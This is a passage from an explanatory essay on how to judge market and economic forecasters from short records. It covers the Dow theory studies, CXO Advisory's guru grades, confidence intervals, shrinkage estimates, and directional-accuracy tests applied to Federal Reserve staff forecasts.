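Cowles thought this success was "not entirely accidental". The record was fairly consistent, with capital gains averaging about 13%, 7%, 13% and 7% a year in four successive decades. The method also had some statistical support. Cowles and Herbert Jones had found that monthly share prices continued in the same direction more often than they reversed, but Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, note that this finding was partly an artefact of averaging.

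The 40-year record looks weaker because nearly all of the forecaster's lead arose between 1928 and 1943. Beating the benchmark by 6.02% a year over those 15½ years produced 2.5 times as much money as the benchmark. The benchmark kept at least 82% of its starting value, so someone who followed the forecasts at least doubled their money, while someone who simply held stocks was left with two-thirds of theirs. The follower therefore ended with at least three times as much as the holder. The advantage over the full 40 years, 14.2% a year against 10.9%, compounds to 3.2 times as much.

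So nearly all of the lead seems to have come from 1928 to 1943, the years Cowles had used to pick this forecaster as the best of 11. The forecasts seem to have done roughly as well as the market from 1903 to 1927, the out-of-sample years that played no part in that choice. This comparison is approximate, since the two calculations use different share indexes and only the 40-year one includes dividends and costs.

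The crash probably explains much of the difference. Woodward (1968), in *The Dow Theory and the Management of Investments*, warned that every method of following market trends beats holding stocks if the test includes 1928 to 1932. An investor who held stocks through the decline lost 79%, while Woodward put the trend follower's profit at 50%. Avoiding this one crash could account for the whole 40-year lead, but it amounts to roughly one successful prediction.

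### How William Peter Hamilton scored both 50% and 60%

Cowles did not name the forecaster with the 40-year record. The description fits three successive writers, but this identification is a guess. Woodward traces the line from William Peter Hamilton, editor of the Wall Street Journal from 1908 to 1929, to Robert Rhea and then to Rhea's partner, Perry Greiner. All three used the Dow theory, which holds that share prices move in long trends and that a signal is reliable only when the industrial and railroad share averages confirm each other.

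If the guess is right, the successful 40-year record began with Hamilton, whom Cowles had already judged to be no better than a coin toss. In the 1933 paper, as Novel Investor reports it, Hamilton made 90 calls about changes in the market and got 45 of them right. Following his calls from 1904 to 1929 would have earned 12% a year, compared with 15.5% for the stocks in the Dow Jones average.

Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reviewed the same evidence, using 255 of Hamilton's editorials from 1902 to 1929, and came to the opposite conclusion. According to LeCompte's summary in *Classic Research*, Hamilton correctly called the market's short-term direction about 60% of the time and was more accurate in bear markets than in bull markets.

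Part of the difference may come from what counts as a call. Suppose a writer takes ten positions on the market, five right and five wrong, and repeats each right one in three editorials but abandons each wrong one after two. The writer is then right on 5 of 10 positions, or 50%, but in 15 of 25 editorials, or 60%. Hamilton's figures would fit this pattern if his 45 right calls had averaged 3.4 editorials each and his 45 wrong ones 2.3. The two studies may not correspond this exactly, but a trend follower tends to repeat a call while it is working and drop it when it fails.

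The result also depends on the horizon, since a prediction of a long decline can be wrong about the next month and right about the next year. Hamilton wrote in 1922 that his method forecast the market's major swings, but not the shorter reactions against them. He believed major swings lasted at least a year, so scoring his forecasts on short-term direction tests something he did not claim to do.

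Judged on the major swings, he would have made at most about 26 separate predictions in 26 years, too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%. The 255 editorials are not 255 independent predictions, because many must have concerned the same swing. Shalen, an economist at the Chicago Board of Trade, describes the calls as bull, bear or neutral, so some did not predict a direction.

The market rose strongly over Hamilton's career, so always predicting a rise might also have been right about 60% of the time. His better accuracy in bear markets counts against this explanation of his record. The Kuipers score is the accuracy on rises plus the accuracy on falls, minus 1. If at least half of the actual moves were rises and Hamilton was better at predicting falls, then 60% accuracy overall means the two accuracies add up to at least 120%. His Kuipers score would be at least 0.20, compared with zero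 for always predicting a rise.

How good Hamilton's returns look also depends on the benchmark. Cowles compared following Hamilton's advice with holding stocks all the time, which was riskier. Suppose Treasury bills paid 5% and the Hamilton portfolio was half as sensitive to market moves as stocks, which returned 15.5%. An investor could have matched that sensitivity by putting half their money in stocks and half in bills, earning ½ × 15.5% + ½ × 5% = 10.25%. Hamilton's 12% would then be 1.75 percentage points higher than expected for its risk.

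This surplus is called alpha. Brown and colleagues built a portfolio that could also bet on falling prices and adjusted it each month to follow Hamilton's calls. Shalen reports that it had an alpha of 4.04% a year and less volatile returns than the market. Dimand and Veloce point out that Rhea had published a similar objection to Cowles's test in 1933.

Brown and colleagues also trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to imitate Hamilton's calls and tested it on later data. It beat holding stocks by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 1930 to 1997, according to a MarketWatch article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Stephen Brown's research on the Dow Theory is featured*. Shalen says the reconstructed rules performed inconsistently from decade to decade and tended to do better in severe bear markets. LeCompte reports that trading costs would have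 prevented large excess returns. The test period also included much of the decline that Woodward left out of his tests because it made every trend-following method look good.

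## Stock-market commentators graded on a few dozen calls each

In the 1930s Cowles compared newsletter writers with random records. *Guru Grades* (2026), by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, grades their modern successors, the strategists, fund managers and columnists who predict the US stock market in public. The firm collected 6,582 forecasts by 68 commentators between 2005 and 2012, and judged 46.9% of them right. A newer tally covers calls made since 2022. By December 2, 2026, it included 1,222 calls, of which 42% were right. Saying "stocks will go higher" on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time.

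As a group, the commentators did worse than they would have by always giving the same answer. Readers of market commentary usually want to know which commentators to listen to, but the individual records are short. In the newer tally, a commentator needs about 20 counted calls to get a grade, and about half of the 21 graded commentators made 45 calls or fewer.

### How CXO Advisory grades a call

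For the earlier tally, CXO Advisory compared each forecast with the later return on the S&P 500 index, over whatever horizon the forecaster seemed to have in mind. It judged calls against the market's normal return instead of zero, and took that return to be 0.1% for a week, 0.6% for a month, 2% for three months, 4% for six months and 8% for a year. A bullish six-month call was therefore counted as wrong if the index rose only 1%. This takes away much of the credit for always predicting a rise, at least in ordinary years.

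The firm left out forecasts that were too vague to grade, and it marked mixed forecasts as both right and wrong. Mike Paulenoff, for example, has 12 forecasts and a score of 35.7%, which is 5 out of 14. Two of his forecasts must therefore have counted as both a hit and a miss.

Grading also takes judgment. In July 2005 Ken Fisher, a money manager and Forbes columnist, predicted "a sweeter world than the bubble brains forecast". Six weeks later he told readers to buy good stocks and hold them. In CXO Advisory's call-by-call record, the S&P 500 rose 5.0% in the year after the first column and 5.2% in the year after the second, but the first call is marked right and the second wrong. This is probably because prices rose in the three months after the first column and slipped after the second. A call that gets the direction right can also be marked wrong because it named too large a gain. In May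 2004 Fisher predicted a 20% gain for the year. The index rose 7.5% over the next six months, well above normal, but the call was still marked wrong.

### What 23 calls can show

Jim Paulsen, who has the second-best score in the newer tally, was right on 14 of 23 calls, or 61%. Under the binomial distribution, a fair coin has a 20% chance of doing at least as well, so Paulsen's record is weak evidence that he is better than a coin.

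A confidence interval gives a fuller answer. For each possible true hit rate, we can ask whether the observed rate would be surprisingly far away from it, and keep the true rates for which it would not. If "surprisingly far" means more than 1.96 standard errors, the rates we keep form the Wilson 95% interval. With h as the observed hit rate, n as the number of calls and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

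[h + z²/(2n) ± z × √(h(1 − h)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval is h ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n), which estimates the standard error from the observed rate. It performs poorly in small samples. For a forecaster who was right ten times out of ten, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that ten calls are enough to rule out future mistakes. The Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the familiar interval is unreliable more often than textbook guidance implies, and they recommend Wilson's as one of two good choices when n is small.

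| | Right | Hit rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 36 of 51 | 71% | 57% to 81% |
| Jim Paulsen | 14 of 23 | 61% | 41% to 78% |
| Ryan Detrick | 45 of 79 | 57% | 46% to 67% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 59 of 139 | 42% | 35% to 51% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 10 of 52 | 19% | 11% to 32% |

Paulsen's interval includes both 45%, which would be about average for this group, and 75%, which would be extraordinary. His true rate is probably not 35% or 85%, but we can't tell whether he is better than a coin flip, or better than always saying "up".

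Yardeni's record is much stronger. A fair coin would get 36 or more of 51 calls right only 0.23% of the time, so his record is good evidence that he beats a coin. It is poor evidence that he beats the constant-call benchmark, because 62% is well inside his interval and someone whose calls each had a 62% chance of being right would do at least as well 13% of the time. The benchmark comparison is also rough, because the 62% comes from the dates of all 1,222 calls, and always saying "up" on Yardeni's own 51 dates might have scored higher or lower.

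If calls are independent, about 95% of the Wilson intervals computed for a large number of forecasters will contain their forecaster's true rate. This doesn't mean Yardeni's true rate has a 95% chance of being between 57% and 81%. That chance depends on how common forecasters with true rates in that range are, which the Wilson calculation doesn't include.

### How many calls would be enough

Suppose a forecaster really is right 60% of the time. How many calls do we need before a test will probably notice? The usual convention is a one-sided test at the 5% level, which a coin-tosser passes one time in twenty, with 80% power, meaning that the skilled forecaster passes four times in five. If p₀ is the rate to beat and p₁ the forecaster's true rate, the number of calls is about:

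n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The forecaster's edge, p₁ − p₀, is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of calls needed.

| True hit rate | Calls needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 53% | 1,700 |

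None of the 21 people in the newer tally has 150 calls. A tougher benchmark requires even more, since distinguishing a true accuracy rate of 70% from 62% takes about 220 calls. Yardeni made 51 counted calls in just under five years, so at that pace he would need about 20 years to reach 220.

It is also hard to tell two commentators' accuracy apart. Sam Stovall was right on 36 of 62 calls, or 58%, which is 12.5 percentage points below Yardeni. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reached a similar conclusion about forecasts that state probabilities. It compared a perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability of each event, with others whose probabilities contained random errors. Over 50 questions, the worst of the others beat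 the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and one with half as much error did so about 24% of the time.

Jarman and Smith, in *Small-number statistics, Common Sense, and Profit*, argue that people need not wait decades for proof before using a forecast. They simulated hurricane seasons in which the average number of storms rises and falls over 24 years, and gave 2,048 imaginary gamblers an imperfect model of the cycle. The gamblers bet against odds that ignored the cycle. After about 15 years roughly nine in ten were ahead, long before anyone could have shown that the model had significant skill. So a record that fails a significance test may still be worth following. But Jarman and Smith built their model to be useful, so someone choosing between market commentators still needs a reason to trust one of them beyond a short record of success.

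### The best of 68

David Nassar, an author of books on day trading, came top of the earlier tally. He was right on 30 of 44 calls, or 68%. A coin would do that well 1.1% of the time, which looks like good evidence of skill until we remember that he was the best of 68. If 68 people with no skill each make 44 independent calls, the chance that at least one of them gets 30 or more right is:

1 − (1 − 0.0113)⁶⁸ = 54%

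The real commentators made between 12 and 352 calls each. Repeating the calculation with their actual numbers gives about 45%, and most of that comes from people with fewer calls than Nassar. A ranking by percentage tends to put people with few calls at both the top and the bottom. Robert Prechter, who made 24 calls, had the lowest score, 20.8%.

Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* points out that Nassar's record is also short, covering only 18 months between 2004 and 2006. CXO Advisory's *David Nassar* adds that the market never fell significantly while he was writing, so his record would not have exposed a habit of predicting rises.

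The 68 commentators' scores vary more than we would expect from luck alone. The Mathematical Investor blog's *A sobering analysis of financial gurus' market forecasts* calculated how many standard errors each score was from 50%, and described the results, which ran from −3.61 to 3.65, as "very much like those of coin-toss experiments". But with 68 coin-tossers, three or four scores should be more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, and the best and worst should be about 2.4 standard errors away. In CXO Advisory's final table, 16 scores are more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, five above and eleven below. Robert McHugh, who was right on 28.6% of 132 calls, is 4.9 standard errors below. Fisher, who was right about two-thirds of the time over 120 calls, is 3.6 above, and the chance that any of 68 coin-tossers would do so well is about 1%.

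So the commentators do seem to differ in some way, and their calls also seem to contain less independent information than the formula assumes.

### Pulling short records towards the average

If commentators do differ, we can use the group to make a better guess about each member. Most people in the earlier tally scored between 35% and 60%, so it is likely that someone with 68% on 44 calls was both fairly good and lucky. A Bayesian estimate allows for this by combining the record with a prior, which describes what we believed before seeing it. A convenient prior works like a set of imaginary earlier calls, m of them, with the group's average hit rate μ:

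estimated true rate = (hits + m × μ) ÷ (calls + m)

We can estimate m from the spread of the scores. In the earlier tally, the commentators' scores have a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Luck alone would give about 6.6 points with records of these lengths. Variances add, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(9.9² − 6.6²) = 7.4 points. The standard prior for this problem is the beta distribution, which has a variance of μ(1 − μ) ÷ (m + 1). Setting μ to the average score of 47.4% and the standard deviation to 7.4 points gives m of about 45.

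| | Calls | Hit rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Nassar | 44 | 68% | 58% |
| Ken Fisher | 120 | 66% | 61% |
| John Buckingham | 17 | 59% | 51% |
| Robert Prechter | 24 | 21% | 38% |

Nassar's 44 calls carry about as much weight as the prior, so his estimated accuracy moves about halfway to the average. Fisher's estimate moves less because his record is longer, and it ends up higher than Nassar's. Buckingham made only 17 calls, and his estimated accuracy ends up close to that of a coin flip.

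These estimates depend on the choice of group. If a commentator belongs to a subgroup that usually does well or badly, the subgroup's average is a better starting point than the average for all commentators.

### Bulls and bears

The most obvious subgroups are bulls and bears. In the newer tally, bullish calls were right 62% of the time and bearish ones 23%. A commentator who matched those rates and was bullish on a share b of their calls would score about 23% + 39% × b.

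| | Bullish calls | Score expected from stance | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hussman | 2% | 24% | 17% |
| Marc Faber | 14% | 28% | 29% |
| Lance Roberts | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| Ed Yardeni | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| Tom Lee | 93% | 59% | 43% |

Across all 21 people, the correlation between the share of bullish calls and the hit rate is 0.82, so how bullish they were accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in their scores. Hussman scored low mostly because he was almost always bearish while the market was rising. A permanent bear scores badly in a rising market however much he knows about companies or the economy. He would have scored very well with the same stance from 2000 to 2002, when the market fell.

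The bulls' 62% is no better than the constant-call benchmark for all dates. If the commentators had known when to be bullish, their bullish calls should have beaten it. Strict grading may hide a little skill, since some bullish calls may have been marked wrong because the market did not reach the targets they named. That might also be why Lee did so much worse than expected from his stance.

Yardeni got 36 of 51 calls right, while someone with his mix of calls would be expected to get about 27. The chance of doing that well is just under 1%, but he was the best of 21 commentators, and the chance that at least one of 21 would do that well is about one in six. For him too, the estimated true rate depends on the choice of prior. With m = 45 as before, shrinking his record towards the group's 42% gives 57%, which is below the constant-call benchmark. Shrinking it towards the 53% expected from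 his mix of calls gives 63%, which is slightly above the benchmark.

Eight people have grades in both tallies, so their first scores can be tested against separate data. If skill lasts, those who did well before 2013 should also have done well since 2022.

| | Earlier score | Score since 2022 | Bullish calls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 90% |
| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 41% |
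| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 49% |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 0% |
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 36% |
| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 13% |

The scores persisted somewhat, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two periods. But the people who scored high in the earlier tally also tend to be more bullish now. After adjusting for the share of bullish calls since 2022, the correlation falls to 0.07. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, but their records are what we would expect if stance persisted rather than skill.

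Other evidence also suggests that commentators tend to stay bullish or bearish. *Converging Guru Accuracies*, by LeCompte, examined the scores of 38 or 39 active commentators when the market fell in 2008 and 2009. If their stances lasted, the fall should have lowered the scores of the bulls, who had done well in the preceding rise, and raised those of the bears. The scores moved closer together, and their average stayed at about 47% because the bears' gains offset the bulls' losses. LeCompte called this evidence limited, and some of the commentators changed their minds.

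Someone who follows the commentators with the best grades may therefore just be choosing the optimists. CXO Advisory also has the language model Claude rate each commentator's latest prediction from 0 (totally bearish) to 100 (totally bullish). On December 2, 2026, the average was 63 for those graded A or B and 44 for those graded D or F. To separate skill at timing the market from optimism, we need tests that correct for the base rate, such as the one applied to Federal Reserve forecasts in the next section.

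### Sixteen misses in a row

Fisher's record would be the hardest of the 68 to explain by luck if his calls were independent, but they plainly aren't. Between May 2007 and September 2008 he made 16 bullish calls in a row, and CXO Advisory marked every one wrong. If a forecaster's calls were independent and each had a two-thirds chance of being right, a run of 16 misses would occur in about one in 600,000 records of 120 calls.

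Fisher wrote roughly once a month, and the firm judged many of his calls over periods of up to a year. His January and February 2008 calls were therefore judged over eleven of the same months. Both times he said to buy, so one crash made both calls wrong. The 2009 recovery then made a string of bullish calls right.

The effective sample size measures how much this matters. Let ρₖ be the correlation between the results of two calls that are k places apart. Then:

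effective sample size ≈ n ÷ [1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)]

Suppose someone makes the same call every month for ten years and we judge each one over the following twelve months. If monthly returns are independent and rises and falls are equally likely, the correlation between the results of calls one month apart is about 0.74. It drops to 0.05 for calls eleven months apart and to zero after that. These correlations add up to 3.9, so the 120 calls carry as much information as 120 ÷ (1 + 2 × 3.9), or about 14, independent ones. The standard error of the hit rate is then about 13 percentage points, instead of 4.6 for 120 independent calls, and a hit rate of 66% is only 1.2 standard errors above 50%.

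This is too harsh on Fisher, because the firm judged some of his calls over shorter periods and he changed his mind. He told readers to stay out of stocks from early 2001 to mid-2002, which was right, and to buy in July 2002, which was slightly early. He then stayed bullish through the crash and the recovery. So he made a handful of big decisions, most of them good. His effective sample size is probably well above 14 and well below 120. At the lower end of that range, his record is no longer surprising for the best of 68 commentators.

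The spread of the 68 scores gives a rough idea of how many independent forecasts the total amounts to once overlap is considered. If every forecast were an independent coin toss, the squared distance of each commentator's score from 50%, measured in standard errors, should average 1, but it averages 3.2. If overlap explained all of the excess, the 6,582 forecasts would be equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because stance also spreads the scores, or lower, because the commentators were all predicting the same market and many would have been wrong together.

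Overlap also raises the number of calls needed. Detecting a forecaster who is right 60% of the time takes 150 calls only if those calls are independent. Someone who publishes a 12-month outlook every month can make 150 calls in under 13 years, but if they never change their mind, those calls provide only as much evidence as about 17 independent ones.

### Does weighting the calls help?

Counting every forecast equally seems crude when some are vague remarks about next week and others are specific predictions for the coming year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, regraded the earlier tally with weights. They kept CXO Advisory's verdicts on which forecasts were right, and gave each forecast a weight for its horizon:

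| Horizon | Weight |
|---|---|
| Up to one month, or none stated | 0.25 |
| Up to three months | 0.50 |
| Up to nine months | 0.75 |
| Longer | 1.00 |

They then multiplied this by 1 for a specific forecast or 0.5 for a vague one, so a specific one-year forecast counts eight times as much as a vague one about next week. "The market will be volatile in the next few days" is vague, because an investor could not act on it alone. A commentator's score is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts.

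A computer program assigned the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon". The researchers tuned it on 14 commentators whose forecasts they had also weighted by hand, and its scores for those 14 differed from the hand-weighted scores by 7.8% on average. The error could be larger for the other 54, since the researchers had not adjusted the keywords to fit them.

Weighting lowered the scores of about 63% of the commentators. LeCompte reports in *Guru Re-grades* that the average commentator moved 4.6 places in the ranking. Among those at the top, Buckingham gained the most, rising from eleventh place to first with a score of 78.7% on 17 forecasts.

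The argument for the weights is that short-term results are mostly noise, while underlying trends have time to show over a year. Even if that is true, unequal weights make a score noisier because it effectively depends on fewer forecasts. Even when the calls are independent, the effective sample size is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). Bailey and colleagues gave 66% of forecasts the lowest horizon weight and 14% the highest. If specificity was unrelated to horizon, the weights cut the effective sample size by about a third. Buckingham's 17 forecasts would then count as only 11 or 12 equally weighted ones, and the Wilson interval around his 78.7% would run from about 50% to 93%.

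Longer forecasts also overlap more. A commentator who repeats a one-year prediction every month gets full weight each time, though most of the repeats add little new information. So the scheme gives the most weight to the least independent calls.

The weights also do not correct for a commentator's tendency to be bullish or bearish. Saville and Kaplan, two of the most bearish people in the newer tally, were 67th and 64th in the earlier ranking and kept those places after the reweighting. If they were near the bottom because they kept predicting falls, giving more weight to their longer and more specific predictions of falls would not help.

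Bailey and colleagues also suggested accounting for the number of forecasts each person made by dividing their score by that number. This rewards people for making fewer forecasts. Prechter, who came last in both rankings, gets 17.0 ÷ 24 = 0.71, while Fisher gets 62.8 ÷ 120 = 0.52.

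## Federal Reserve forecasts of growth and inflation: testing the two-by-two table

Federal Reserve staff write economic forecasts, long known as the Greenbook, before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. Sinclair, Stekler and Kitzinger (2007), in *Directional Forecasts of GDP and Inflation*, checked whether the forecasts for 1966 to 1997 correctly predicted if real GDP would rise or fall during a quarter and if the inflation rate would go up or down. They counted "no change" as a fall and compared the forecasts with the official figures released 45 to 60 days after the quarter ended, so later revisions did not affect the results.

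The table shows the output forecasts that the staff made in the last month of the quarter they were forecasting.

| | Output rose | Output fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast a rise | 113 | 6 | 119 |
| Staff forecast a fall | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 118 | 21 | 139 |

The staff were right 128 times out of 139, or 92%. Forecasting a rise every time would have been right 85% of the time, only 7 percentage points less, but it would have missed all 21 falls, 15 of which the staff predicted. We need a measure that doesn't reward always predicting the more common direction, and a way to test whether a good score could be luck.

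### Merton's condition and the Kuipers score

Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, worked out when a forecast of direction is worth something to an investor. Let r be the share of rises that the forecaster calls correctly and f the share of falls. The forecast has value if

r + f > 1

To see why, let b be the base rate of rises. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rise after the forecaster says "up" is:

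b × r ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

If r + f = 1, then 1 − f equals r, and the expression reduces to b. The forecaster says "up" just as often before falls as before rises, so we learn nothing from the forecast. If r + f is greater than 1, "up" makes a rise more likely and "down" makes it less likely. For the Fed staff, r is 113/118 and f is 15/21, which add up to 1.67. Output fell in 15% of all cases, but in 75% of the cases in which the staff forecast a fall.

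The Kuipers score, used in meteorology, is r − (1 − f), or r + f − 1, so Merton's condition holds exactly when the score is positive. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the score in 1884, long before Merton's work, after John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were right. Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. But he had correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes with few false alarms, which gave him a Kuipers score of 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the Fed staff.

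Henriksson and Merton (1981) point out in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II* that a hit rate above 50% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast to have value. A forecaster who always says "up", whom they compare to a stopped clock, has r = 1 and f = 0, so the sum is 1 however often the series rises. A forecast can also have value with a hit rate below 50%. If a series rises 90% of the time and a forecaster calls 40% of the rises and all of the falls, the hit rate is only 46%, but the Kuipers score is 0.40 and every "up" call is right.

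Merton's condition has two practical limits. First, it assumes that the chance of a correct call does not depend on the size of the move. Forecaster C in the section on interest rates, who called every small move correctly and both large ones wrongly, lost $500 despite a Kuipers score of 0.60. Second, a forecast with some value may be no use to a particular person. The optimistic forecaster in the company-loan example has a score of 0.33, but when the bank charged 5.8% for a fixed rate, the company was better off ignoring the forecasts and letting its rate float.

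### Henriksson and Merton's exact test

In a short record, r and f can add up to more than 1 by luck. Henriksson and Merton's test measures how easily that could happen. Suppose there are T periods with R rises and F falls, and the forecaster says "up" U times. If the calls have nothing to do with the outcomes, every way of placing the U "up" calls among the T periods is equally likely. The chance that exactly k of them land on rises is then:

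P(k) = C(R, k) × C(F, U − k) ÷ C(T, U)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The p-value is the chance that unrelated calls would do at least this well. It equals the sum of P(k) for every k at or above the observed number of correctly called rises. This is the same calculation as Fisher's exact test, which statisticians had used since the 1930s to check whether two yes-or-no variables are related.

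A forecaster gains no advantage here by favoring the more common direction, because the calculation treats the numbers of rises and "up" forecasts as fixed. McIntosh and Dorfman (1991), in *Qualitative Forecast Evaluation*, illustrate this with 12 forecasts of hog prices, which rose eight times and fell four times.

| Forecast | Rises called | Falls called | Hit rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
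| Average of two statistical models | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Average of the two models and experts | 5 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 75% | 0.07 |
| Experts alone | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 67% | 0.14 |
| Always "up" | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 67% | 1.00 |

The two averages have the same hit rate, but the one that includes the experts has half the p-value because it correctly predicted all four falls. The experts alone made one more mistake than the average of the two models, but their p-value is slightly smaller. None of the p-values is below 0.05, which is unsurprising with only four falls in the sample.

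Henriksson and Merton recommend a one-sided test, which counts only unusually good records as evidence. Forecasts that were reliably wrong would also be useful, since we could do the opposite, but Henriksson and Merton think a forecaster with that much information would notice and reverse them.

### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

The most widely used alternative comes from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, who first applied it to surveys in which British and French manufacturers reported on prices and demand. Let P be the hit rate, x the share of calls that are "up" and y the share of periods in which the series rises. Unrelated calls would be right with probability:

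P* = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The first term is the chance that an "up" call meets a rise, and the second is the chance that a "down" call meets a fall. The test statistic is the gap between P and P*, divided by its standard error:

PT = (P − P*) ÷ √[V(P) − V(P*)]

V(P) = P*(1 − P*) ÷ T

V(P*) = [(2y − 1)² x(1 − x) + (2x − 1)² y(1 − y)] ÷ T + 4xy(1 − x)(1 − y) ÷ T²

V(P) is the usual variance of a hit rate. The test subtracts V(P*) because P* is estimated from the same data and partly moves with P. If calls and outcomes are unrelated, PT follows the standard normal distribution in a large sample, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

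The formula is less complicated than it looks. If we write 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and let c be the correlation between calls and outcomes, it simplifies to:

PT = c × T ÷ √(T − 1)

That is very close to c × √T. The numerator of the original version, P − P*, equals 2y(1 − y) times the Kuipers score, so the test statistic and the score always have the same sign, positive if a record is better than guesswork and negative if it is worse. For the Fed staff's 139 output forecasts, P is 0.921, P* is 0.749 and PT is about 8, a value that would be practically impossible to get by luck if the forecasts were independent.

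The test is undefined when all the forecasts go the same way. If x is 1, P and P* both equal y, and V(P) equals V(P*), so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. The same thing happens if the series only ever rises or only ever falls. An undefined result is reasonable in these cases, because nobody can learn from such a record whether the forecaster can tell rises from falls. The exact test gives a p-value of 1, which likewise means that the record provides no evidence of skill.

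### Three p-values for the same 15 calls

The choice of test rarely matters with large samples, but it can with small ones. *Directional Accuracy Score and Pesaran-Timmermann test in Python*, a web page with code for the test, includes an example with 15 periods.

| | Value rose | Value fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Forecast "down" | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

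The forecaster was right 11 times, or 73%, and the Kuipers score is 6/7 − 3/8 = 0.48. For the Pesaran–Timmermann test:

P* = 9/15 × 7/15 + 6/15 × 8/15 = 0.493

PT = (0.733 − 0.493) ÷ √(0.0167 − 0.0018) = 1.97

The one-sided p-value is 0.02. For the coin-toss binomial, we add up the chances of 11 or more heads in 15 tosses:

(1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 32,768 = 0.06

For the exact test, we add the chances that six or seven of the nine "up" calls would land on the seven rises:

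[C(7, 6) × C(8, 3) + C(7, 7) × C(8, 2)] ÷ C(15, 9) = (392 + 28) ÷ 5,005 = 0.08

So the same record passes the usual 5% threshold on one test and fails it on the other two.

Most of the difference between the two p-values arises because a small table allows only a few possible results. With the totals fixed, moving an "up" call from a fall to a rise also moves a "down" call from a rise to a fall, which corrects two mistakes. The number of correct calls can therefore be 9, 11 or 13, but not 10 or 12. The exact test adds the full 7.8% chance of getting 11 to the 0.6% chance of getting 13. The Pesaran–Timmermann test uses a smooth curve instead and counts only the area beyond 11, which leaves out about half the chance of getting 11. Counting the area from 10, halfway between 9 and 11, raises its p-value to 0.08, the same as the exact test's.

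The binomial test allows 10 and 12 correct calls, so its steps are smaller and its result lies in between. Its main weakness is the assumption that guesses are right half the time. Henriksson and Merton warn that the test is appropriate only if there is strong reason to believe the forecaster is equally good at calling rises and falls. The assumption matters little in this example, where P* is 49%, but in the Fed's output data someone who always forecast growth would easily pass the test.

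For 15 calls, the exact test is the safest choice. Among forecasters with no skill who end up with these totals, 8.4% would pass the Pesaran–Timmermann test at its nominal 5% level. The exact test is too strict, because a forecaster with these totals could pass it at the 5% level only by calling all seven rises correctly, which would happen by chance just 0.6% of the time. It will therefore often miss real skill. The record above is only mildly encouraging.

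The Pesaran–Timmermann test is not always too lenient in small samples. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, simulated forecasts with no skill. At the 5% level, the test passed 4.2% of them with 20 independent periods. It was a little too lenient with 50 periods, at 7.7%, and about right with 500. The error for one table can be much larger than the average over all the tables that might have occurred.

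The routine in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, leaves out the term divided by T² and reports a two-sided p-value by default. For the 15 calls it would give 0.057, more than twice the figure above, mostly because a two-sided test counts unusually bad records as well as good ones.

### Growth and inflation together

Sinclair and colleagues wanted to know if the Fed staff could forecast output and inflation jointly. The same economists produce both forecasts at the same time and present them together. Policymakers also use them together, so a forecaster who gets output right but inflation wrong could give bad advice. Growth with rising inflation may call for higher interest rates, while falling output with falling inflation may call for lower ones.

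They therefore sorted each forecast and each outcome into one of four combinations, which gives a four-by-four table. A forecast is right only if it gets both directions right. These are the counts for forecasts made in the last month of the quarter.

| Staff forecast | Output up, inflation up | Output up, inflation down | Output down, inflation up | Output down, inflation down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
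| Output up, inflation up | 49 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Output up, inflation down | 7 | 43 | 0 | 4 |
| Output down, inflation up | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Output down, inflation down | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The correct forecasts on the diagonal add up to 100 out of 139, or 72%. If forecasts and outcomes had been unrelated, we would expect about 52. (One output forecast counted as correct in the two-by-two table is counted as wrong here, which makes no real difference.)

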